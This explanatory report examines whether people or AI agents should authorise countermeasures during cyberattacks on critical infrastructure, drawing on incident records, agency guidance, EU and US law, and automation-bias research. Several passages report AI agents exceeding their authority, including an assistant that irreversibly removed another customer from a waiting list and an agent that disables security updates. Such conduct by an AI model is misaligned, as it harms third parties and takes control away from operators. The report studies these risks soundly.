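In past crises, people often had the advantage of being able to work without the computers. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, which wrongly calls the attack Stuxnet, puts the number of people affected at 250,000. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Colonial also ran some local lines manually, and its employees collected readings along the pipeline while the company could not monitor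 its OT network.

Colonial could not do this everywhere. Its operations team judged that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker than running the whole pipeline by hand. Blount told the senators that many of the people who once ran such infrastructure manually are retiring or have already gone.

The argument from surprise therefore relies on skills that automation tends to weaken. As a security vendor's executive notes in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, CISA and its partner agencies warn in their guidance on AI in OT that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If nobody at the water utility has dosed chlorine by hand for five years, the operator's authority to switch off the AI is of little use.

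### Deceiving the AI and deceiving people

A false explanation planted in the data can fool a language model, while a person could check it by calling the vendor or going to look at the pump.

Attackers deceive people too, sometimes with the same material. At the larger Polish plant, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers, the intruder added a firewall rule that let any traffic through to one device. The rule's name imitated that of an institution already in the configuration, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026. At some of the wind and solar sites, the intruder named another rule "Microsoft Update". An administrator skimming the list could easily miss both, and so could a model.

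Even a check by phone can fail. In 2017, intruders broke into Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. When its security team added a second login step, the intruders changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the login codes, according to E&E News. An analyst who calls a vendor using a number from such a list may reach the attacker.

The remaining difference is scale, because a cover story that fools one model may work at every utility that runs it, at any hour, while an attacker has to fool shift operators one plant at a time. This is an inference from how the systems work.

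An AI agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker's involvement. In 2026, agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, concluded that defenders should still adopt them, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk tasks and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. In August, the Directorate commented on a press report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place in a gym class. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. Little was at stake, but an agent that interprets "contain the intruder" just as loosely might well shut down something the operator needs.

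### Someone has to answer for the outcome

If a countermeasure cuts off a town's water, residents can demand an explanation from a manager, who can be publicly proved wrong and lose the job. A model can't be held accountable in this way. The joint guidance states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." After the Colonial attack, for example, committees of both houses of Congress questioned Blount within five weeks. He explained who ordered the shutdown, defended it, and apologised for the disruption. Sharma and Pursiainen worry that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners.

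However, accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. A plant manager already answers for automatic shutdowns that nobody approved. Requiring approval can even weaken accountability. Suppose the utility's contractor gives an analyst 30 seconds to approve an action on a dosing controller he has never seen. If the action turns out to be a mistake, his name is on the decision, although the manager who designed the arrangement had far more power to prevent it. Whatever the legal effect of his approval, the accountability argument supports naming a responsible person who has the time and knowledge to decide, rather than just requiring someone to click a button.

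### How fast attacks move

The case for autonomy begins with time. Security companies publish averages for how quickly intruders spread through a network, but they draw them from their own customers' incidents and often sell products that promise a faster response. Official investigations give fewer figures, but with clock times. CERT Polska reconstructed this sequence at the smaller Polish plant:

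| Time in December 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the 18th | The intruder scans a private mobile network, finds a plant controller with a default password, and reaches the plant's OT network through it |
| Sunday the 21st | The intruder scans the plant's network for industrial equipment |
| Christmas Day | The intruder connects to three of the plant's controllers |
| The 29th, about 5:30 | The intruder's activity on the day of the attack begins |
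| About 7:00 | The turbine and the water treatment system stop |
| About 7:30 | Staff begin the recovery |
| About 10:10 | The intruder's activity in the plant ends, after nearly five hours |

Some steps in that sequence happened much faster than a person could review them. The intruder changed the addresses and passwords of ten network devices so that staff could not reach them, and CERT Polska concluded from the timing that a program had made the changes. The destruction at the wind and solar sites was also at least partly automated. Such sites usually have no staff present who could approve a countermeasure.

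At the larger plant, the attacker used a wiper, which is malware that destroys files. To work quickly, it overwrites at most 4,096 stretches of 16 bytes in each file, so it can ruin a file of any size by writing no more than 64 kilobytes. The attacker launched it across the network, and it had started on more than 100 machines when the plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software stopped it. EDR software watches what programs do on each computer and can halt them. It had planted decoy files at the plant and reacted when the wiper began to change them. If an analyst had needed one minute per machine to approve blocking the wiper, the hundredth machine would have waited an hour and 40 minutes.

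Staffing strengthens the case against human authority, since SOCs struggle to keep junior analysts and attacks often come when few people are on duty. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruder worked on a Sunday, on Christmas Day, and before dawn on the day of the attack. The Colonial employee found the ransom note before 5:00 a.m. A tired analyst who gets an approval request at such an hour can't judge it as carefully as advocates of human authority assume.

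The timeline of the Polish attack also counts against the argument from speed. The intruder could reach the smaller plant for 11 days before doing any damage there. At the larger plant, suspicious activity began in March, nine months before the wiper ran, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was behind all of it. Much of that early activity took place during ordinary business hours. People had time to decide, but they needed to be alerted to the login attempts and network scans. An AI that sorts alerts and investigates could do that without the power to act.

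An AI model is not necessarily quick either. Gao and colleagues' agent needed about 20 minutes for a short plan, while the decoy files needed no planning. Attackers run into similar limits. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used on the Polish manufacturer that same day. The wiper's method was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting whole files, but it was significantly slower.

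Whether to wait for approval depends on four quantities. Suppose that an AI proposes a harmful action with probability q, that the action would cost H, that a reviewer catches a share r of such errors, and that waiting for the reviewer costs L on average. Ignoring cases in which the reviewer blocks a good action, approval is worthwhile when

qrH > L

About three in ten containments in Barnes's simulation were wrong. If we assume that reviewers would catch half of these errors, requiring approval would be worthwhile as long as the delay did less than 15% as much damage as a wrong action. The arguments for human authority mostly concern the damage from wrong actions, while the argument from speed concerns the damage from delay. Wrongly closing the utility's remote-access gateway for an hour would do little damage, so a short delay could do more. Wrongly stopping the chlorine pumps would do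 a lot of damage. If reviewers catch almost no errors, approval only adds delay, however dangerous the action.

### Protection that already acts alone

Power grids have long relied on machines that operate without human approval. A protective relay detects a fault, such as a short circuit, and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second. Equipment would burn before an operator could respond. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for cases like this, where people are physically too slow, provided that the system is safe by design and has fallback mechanisms.

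The attack on Petro Rabigh is the hardest case for the view that people should have the last word. The intruders installed Triton, malware designed to take over the Triconex safety controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. In June 2017, one controller tripped part of the complex offline. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. CyberScoop reports how Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, explained this: the outage came on a Saturday evening with a skeleton crew, and the first inquiry covered mechanical and engineering faults but not a cyber attack.

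On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped again, and engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens. This time, investigators found the malware on at least six controllers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) described the shutdown and the malware in an alert that December. The account of the June trip is less certain because it rests on press reports that draw on Gutmanis and on unnamed sources in E&E News. The reports agree on the main point, that people restarted a plant whose safety system an intruder had already reached.

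The automatic system had made the right decision twice, and people had explained the first one away. But its success owed a good deal to luck. According to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*, the August shutdown happened because a controller detected an anomaly when the malware tried to reprogram it. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had probably not meant to cause a shutdown. Malware that caused no anomaly might have stayed in the controllers and disabled them during a real emergency. Attackers also targeted automatic protection in Poland, where they deleted essential files from protective relays at two of the renewable sites, leaving the relays unable to restart.

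At Petro Rabigh, the malware could overwrite only controllers that someone had left in "program" mode. Leaving a controller in that mode and restarting without checking for an intruder were both human errors, and neither came from acting too slowly. The automatic stop was safe, so asking an operator first would have gained nothing. But restarting exposed people to whatever had caused the stop, so that decision needed a person who would ask whether somebody had tampered with the controllers.

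The July 2024 failure of software from the security company CrowdStrike shows the opposite danger. Its EDR product is the same kind of tool that stopped the wiper in Poland. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed machines often had to be repaired by hand. The software had deep access to each machine and received the update nearly everywhere at once. There was no attacker and no decision to contain anything.

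A reviewer at a hospital would have had no practical way to spot the fault in the file, but sending the update to a few machines first would have exposed it. The main lesson is to limit how many machines one automatic action can affect before anyone sees the result. The incident does not prove that a person should approve everything such software does, because approval adds little safety when the person has no way to evaluate the action.

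In investigators' accounts of these incidents, no AI model chose the countermeasure. Relays, safety controllers and decoy files follow logic that engineers wrote and could test. Their record is a good argument for fast automatic protection, but weak evidence for an agent that works out its own response.

### Deciding in advance

People can hold authority over an action without approving it each time, because a rule they set in advance is also a human decision. The engineer who sets a relay's trip current holds authority in this way, as does the engineer who sets the limit in the water utility's safety system.

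Sharma and Pursiainen call one form of this "human in command". People set the goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and thresholds for escalation, and the AI may act only within them. They recommend it for crises, where someone has to answer politically, legally and ethically for the trade-offs. People can also be given authority in advance. At Colonial, everyone from the chief executive to field operators could stop work if they believed the systems were unsafe. The company had settled this before the attack, so the supervisor did not have to wake Blount for permission.

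Deciding in advance removes much of the conflict between speed and judgement. The safety engineer, the shift operator and the manager can discuss a rule during working hours, with the drawings in front of them and the hospital's needs in mind. The rule can then take effect at 3:00 without any of them having to be awake. If it turns out to be wrong, residents know whom to ask.

Rules written in advance cover only the situations their writers imagined. A rule that isolates any computer on which a program alters a decoy file is sensible for office laptops, but it might black out the operators' screens during a chlorine leak. Sharma and Pursiainen's warning about surprise applies here, since no list of thresholds anticipates every chain of failures. Someone who knows enough about the plant to judge when to suspend a rule must still have the power to do so.

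An advance decision also covers only what the person making it could foresee. Suppose the utility's manager signs a rule that lets software close the remote-access gateway if a vendor's account reaches the engineering workstation at night. The software must wake the analyst and leave the dosing controllers alone. If the gateway closes at 3 a.m., the manager has decided that it should close, even though she is asleep. Suppose instead she tells an AI agent to contain any threat it finds, and the agent stops the chlorine pumps. She is still responsible for having given it that power, but nobody at the utility decided that the pumps should stop.

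## What do laws and official guidance require?

The law sets few limits on what the water utility's manager may let software do alone, such as closing the gateway at night. Binding rules in the EU and the United States mostly cover incident plans and reporting deadlines, and EU rules also cover how companies design certain AI systems. Government agencies advise on which actions an AI may take alone, but operators are not legally required to follow that advice.

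### What the agencies advise

The most cautious advice for plants is CISA's guidance on AI in OT, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can invent information and may not be reliable enough. They say operators should limit, but not necessarily eliminate, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. Because adding AI always creates new ways for a plant to fail, the agencies want operators to cover these failures in the incident response plan and the functional safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Companies that sell security products for plants, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document.

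The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. People should approve any action for which an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and people, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. In one of the guidance's examples, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The document deals with agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in OT.

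The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its own advice on AI in cyber defence the same month, and it allows more automation. When several incidents happen at once, AI may carry out several playbooks in parallel at machine speed. Autonomous actions have to be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". In the same list, the Centre asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", but nearly every containment measure changes the state of something. Closing the utility's gateway is reversible, so the first rule allows AI to do it autonomously, while the second seems to forbid this. The rules are consistent only if approval in advance counts as human approval, which is probably what the Centre means.

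The three documents agree on the main points. A person should approve high-impact actions, and the incident response plan should cover failure or compromise of the AI. All three would rule out an agent that stops the chlorine pumps without a person's approval. They are less clear about the gateway. None of them sets a measurable threshold for "high impact" or "low risk", so each operator has to set its own.

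### Where NIST is more permissive

*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a two-page concept note for a planned NIST document for operators of critical infrastructure. It gives examples of AI systems that operators may use and of features that would make them more trustworthy. The first example is AI agents for "autonomous cybersecurity incident response", with guardrails that have been tested, evaluated, validated and verified. The note does not mention human approval for these agents. It names human-in-the-loop oversight only for systems that monitor compliance and risk.

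The December guidance from CISA and its partners relies on a person to stop a bad action, while the concept note relies on testing done beforehand. This contrast may read too much into an omission from a short list of examples. Sheh and Stanley also say that critical infrastructure needs deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation. An agent built on a language model does not behave deterministically, so it could meet that requirement only if fixed rules around it blocked every unsafe action. Published tests of such agents, including Barnes's simulation, used office networks, so an operator could not cite them as proof that the guardrails would work in a plant.

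By June 2026, NIST had not issued a draft of the profile. Its *Concept Note* page had the note and a mailing list for people who wanted to comment, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the April note as the latest step. NIST is also revising the framework that the profile will be based on.

A second NIST profile, the Cyber AI Profile, is further along. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft in December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It adds AI-specific priorities to the Cybersecurity Framework. The profile is voluntary, but a law firm's client alert, Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026), argues that it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. Voluntary guidance usually acquires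 legal force this way. A court deciding whether an operator was careless will ask what a careful operator would have done, and the injured party's lawyer will cite the guidance as evidence.

### When the agent itself is the incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by AI agents. The practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The document uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order required agencies to adopt the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

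The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI causes a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident the computer system is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, the devices that move valves and other machinery. An action that follows from a prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because an adversary instructed the agent.

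The distinction between a rogue agent and a deceived one could cause trouble during a response. If the utility's agent stops the chlorine pumps, staff may need days to find out whether planted text caused it, but the pumps need attention within minutes. A plan with separate procedures for the two cases should therefore start both with the same steps.

NIST plans to update the incident-response guide that Nelson and colleagues revised in 2025, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent in November. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cyber security incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction. In September NIST released a draft fourth revision of its OT security guide. The draft's summary of changes lists new material on water systems and network monitoring but does not mention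 AI.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, such as a system that monitors water pressure. The recital excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes". So a tool that sorts alerts for a SOC or closes the utility's remote-access gateway normally falls outside the entry, and the high-risk duties don't apply.

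The exclusion is less certain for an AI that can act on the plant. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and the Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property. For example, a vendor might sell a cyber security agent that can stop the chlorine pumps to keep an intruder from using them. Because the agent's failure could make people ill, a lawyer could argue either that it is a safety component or that the exclusion covers it.

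Whether a system is high-risk under the Act also depends on the intended purpose stated in the vendor's instructions and sales material. An operator can change the classification by giving the system a new purpose, as the utility would if it set a SOC agent that is not high-risk to watch chlorine readings and stop the dosing line when they look dangerous. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The utility would then be responsible for the documentation and testing that it expected from its supplier.

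The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, even for a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. A human on the loop can satisfy this if they have enough time and information to intervene. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving an analyst 30 seconds to judge a controller he has never seen would be hard to defend under that article.

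These duties are not yet in force for critical infrastructure. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until 2 August 2028. An operator that buys a response agent today cannot rely on the Act to make its vendor build in a stop function, so it has to ask for one in the contract.

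### Plans and reporting deadlines

The existing binding rules for operators cover incidents in general. The main one in the EU is the 2022 NIS2 directive, which covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and other sectors. It applies through each member state's own legislation, which most states failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline. Article 21 requires organisations to manage their cyber risks, including through incident handling, backups and crisis management. The preamble encourages the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks, but the directive has no rule on which countermeasures an AI may take.

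NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises, among other things, the availability of a service, whether or not an attacker caused it. If an AI agent wrongly isolates the operator screens and the water supply fails, the utility may have to report its own defensive measure as a significant incident. The US federal definition, which NIST uses, is narrower. It covers events that happen without authority or break a rule, so a countermeasure that the operator authorised doesn't fit it well.

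The United States has no general equivalent of NIS2. Operators have to follow rules for individual sectors, most of which are older than today's AI agents. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, conclude that few guardrails for AI have emerged. They compare the spread of AI in American infrastructure to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with.

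The electricity grid has the most detailed rule. CIP-008 is a mandatory reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which a federal regulator oversees. It applies to control systems whose loss would have a medium or high impact on the grid. Their owners need a plan that defines people's roles and explains how to identify, classify and respond to incidents, including steps such as containment. They must test the plan at least every 15 months. If they learn something from a test or a reportable incident, they must update the plan within 90 days of that test or incident.

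CIP-008 requires an owner to update its incident response plan within 60 days of a change in roles, responders or technology that the owner judges would affect its ability to carry out the plan. Handing containment to an AI agent looks like such a change, but an owner who regards the agent as just another feature of existing software might not update the plan.

After the Colonial attack, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued security directives for the most critical pipelines and has renewed them since. They require an incident response plan that covers isolating infected devices and separating IT from OT, and that names by position who is responsible for each measure. Operators must exercise parts of the plan every year. The requirement to name a position is hard to reconcile with an agent that picks its own measures, because the plan must still name a responsible position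 for each one.

The reporting deadlines differ as follows:

| Rule | Whom it binds | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors in the EU | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| CIP-008 | Owners and operators of medium- and high-impact grid control systems | Within one hour of determining that an incident is reportable; attempted attacks by the end of the next day |
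| TSA pipeline directives | Pipelines that TSA has designated as critical | Within 24 hours of identifying an incident |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred; ransom payments within 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

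The CIRCIA deadlines come from the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and they don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. The proposed rule would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the utility in the example would have to report. Water systems above that size must already assess the risks to their computer systems and keep an emergency response plan, which they review every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cyber security to routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued.

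Most of these deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an incident. They were written with people in mind, and that moment is harder to identify when an AI investigates alerts. If the utility's software classifies the vendor's login as an intrusion at 3:00 and an analyst first reads the result at 8:00, a regulator could plausibly count from either time. An operator can reduce the risk of missing a deadline by stating in its plan who decides that an incident is reportable and by having the software alert that person at any hour.

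### Who answers for a wrong shutdown

Suppose an AI agent at the utility mistakes maintenance for an attack and stops the chlorine pumps, and residents fall ill. No EU or US statute assigns liability for this specific case. A court would apply general negligence, contract and product liability law, which varies by country and US state.

The operator would normally be held responsible first, because the duties above fall on the organisation that runs the service and none of those rules exempts decisions made by software. After the Colonial attack, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against the company, alleging that its poor preparation for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually had added to the disruption. A utility that lets an AI stop its pumps without a workable fallback could face a similar allegation.

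An operator can be answerable to a regulator for a failure without having to compensate everyone it harms. During the 1977 New York blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building and sued the power company, Consolidated Edison. Another court had already held the company to a jury's finding of gross negligence for the blackout. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that the company owed the tenant no duty, because his landlord held the contract for electricity on the stairs. The judges wanted to limit liability for a citywide failure. Other courts may set different limits, but an AI-triggered shutdown that affected a whole region would raise the same concern.

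Whether the operator can pass the cost on to the vendor depends mainly on their contract. The closest test so far is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims including gross negligence, which could get around such a cap, without deciding their merits. A vendor of response agents could also argue that the customer chose the agent's permissions, a defence that was less available to CrowdStrike.

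CISA and its partners advise operators, before buying an AI product, to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to disclose what AI the product contains and to notify them if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also let the operator disable AI features. These terms don't decide who pays for a failure, but a vendor that knew of a fault and didn't disclose it would be in a much weaker position.

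In Europe, injured residents will be able to seek compensation more directly from the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced if a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a weakness in the software. That could matter a great deal if planted text misled the agent. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the utility could not use the directive to recover its own losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

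The employee who approved the shutdown is the least likely of the three to pay. In most legal systems, employers are liable for mistakes their staff make in the course of their work, although gross negligence can change that. Managers are more exposed. NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its cyber security measures, and requires member states to ensure that managers can be held liable for infringements. Some official advice places responsibility on more junior staff. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants accountability for outcomes to remain with "the human cyber defender". If an operator copied this phrase into its plan, an analyst could be blamed within the company, but the phrase would not change who has to compensate people outside it.

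The outcome of any dispute would also depend on the records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to tell which one caused an error. CISA asks operators to log an AI's actions under an identity distinct from any human user's. If the utility's agent acts through the analyst's account, the log will name the analyst as the person who stopped the pumps, and he may have trouble proving otherwise.

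A court might someday have to decide whether an operator was negligent for not using AI. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges and cargo in a storm off the American east coast. Their radio receivers did not work, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tugs carried reliable receivers at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper*, named after one of the tugs. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a utility whose analysts were asleep while malware spread. As long as AI agents keep isolating healthy machines in tests, the utility could fairly reply that the radios had a much better record.

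## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes, but seeing its answer can make them miss more. In the most relevant experiment, professional security analysts who saw an AI's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the AI. If reviewers miss the errors, requiring their approval only adds delay.

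### Why people overlook a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, or to miss problems the machine misses. At the water utility, an analyst might wrongly approve a reboot of a dosing controller because they didn't ask what the pump would do. They might also miss an intruder because they never look at logins the AI has cleared. An approval gate can only help with wrong advice, because the AI proposes no action when it fails to detect an attack.

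According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow incorrect advice because they overlook signs of error or consider the machine's judgement better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts also makes this more likely. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the utility's software lets an analyst approve with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection, the analyst will probably lean towards approval.

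The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which is often the hardest part of the job. Even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Manual skills fade without practice. An operator who takes over suddenly may also not know what state the process is in or what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

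*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but people with more automation generally did worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action, which in incident response is the step from an AI that investigates to one that proposes countermeasures. The experiments used conventional automation, so they don't show how large the effect is with a language model that also argues for its proposal.

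### Are people and AI together better than either alone?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This effect is small but unlikely to be chance.

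The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, combinations also gained where people alone were better than the AI at the task. A likely reason is that people who are worse than the AI at a task also find it hard to tell when to overrule it. The combinations still did better on average than people working alone, so the result is not a reason to keep AI from analysts, but it does cast doubt on the idea that adding a person to a good AI always makes decisions safer.

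Some results from newer experiments with language models are more encouraging. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people classified emails as phishing or legitimate, and 24 people classified records of network traffic as normal or hostile. None was a professional analyst. The researchers scored the answers with the F1 measure, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls with false alarms and missed attacks. On emails, people alone scored 0.81, the AI alone 0.75, and the two together 0.84. On network traffic, the scores were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.77.

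In both tasks, people working with the AI, GPT-4, did better than either alone. On the traffic records, people and GPT-4 tended to make different errors. GPT-4 raised no false alarms but missed half the intrusions, while people missed somewhat fewer but raised some false alarms. However, everyone classified traffic alone first and with the AI second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each person saw only six emails or four traffic records.

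Tariq and colleagues also recorded whether participants changed their answers. In 28 cases, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. In 8 cases, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer although the AI had the right one. Over-reliance caused fewer errors than ignoring good advice did. Teaching staff to distrust the AI may therefore do more harm than good, at least when the AI is usually right and both kinds of error are equally serious.

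*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the expert's first estimate was on the opposite side of a 25% threshold from the AI's, and the expert then switched to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement (about 7% of the time), but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

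*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, reports similar rates. People switched to incorrect AI advice in 3.9% or 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. For an approval gate, the relevant figure is how often people go along with the AI when it is wrong. The pathology figure understates this because its denominator includes all AI-supported assessments, even those where the AI was right.

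### What happened when analysts received wrong advice

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured this with 167 professional analysts. Each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 had no AI. Another group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a short justification. A third group of 59 got the emails in the AI's order, with the suspicious ones first, but did not know an AI was involved.

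The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. In every queue, he gave one real attack a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict, each with a justification that did not obviously conflict with the email. The table shows how often analysts reached the wrong conclusion.

| The AI's verdict | What the email really was | Analysts wrong, without AI | Analysts wrong, with AI |
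|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Attack | 18% | 12% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Attack | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, and the other two could be due to chance. Compared with working without the AI, analysts raised far fewer false alarms when it correctly called an email benign, but missed many more attacks when it wrongly did so. When the AI wrongly called an email malicious, analysts agreed about half the time, but they made nearly as many errors without it. Bono takes the similar error rates, and the extra time that analysts spent on malicious emails, as evidence that they did not simply accept the AI's malicious verdicts.

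Bono had told analysts in the AI group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and the queue matched those figures. A short calculation suggests why knowing this did not protect them from the agent's mistakes. An email the agent has cleared has a 5% chance of being an attack. Analysts without the AI suspected 83% of the attacks in the fourth row, but also 35% of the harmless emails in the second. An analyst's own suspicion therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.4 (83 divided by 35), which raises the chance from 5% to about 11%.

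Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. Analysts who set their suspicion aside and agreed with the AI were therefore acting fairly sensibly, even though attacks got through. The calculation treats suspicion as a yes or no, and a strong suspicion would deserve more weight. The stakes in a plant are also different. If overlooking an intruder does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, an 11% chance of an attack is ample reason to investigate. Reviewers need to know that, because they can't work out from a general instruction to be careful when to overrule a machine that is right 19 times out of 20.

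Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the AI about cleared emails and that reviewing them takes time. In his data, the shorter queue accounted for about four-fifths of the gain in attacks found per minute. But his figures also show that the team misses more attacks this way. If the agent finds 80% of attacks, as in the experiment, and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team catches 70%. Analysts who also reviewed the cleared emails would find 54% of the remaining 20%, raising the total to 81%. An employer may accept that difference for phishing reports, but it would be hard to justify for logins to a utility's engineering workstation.

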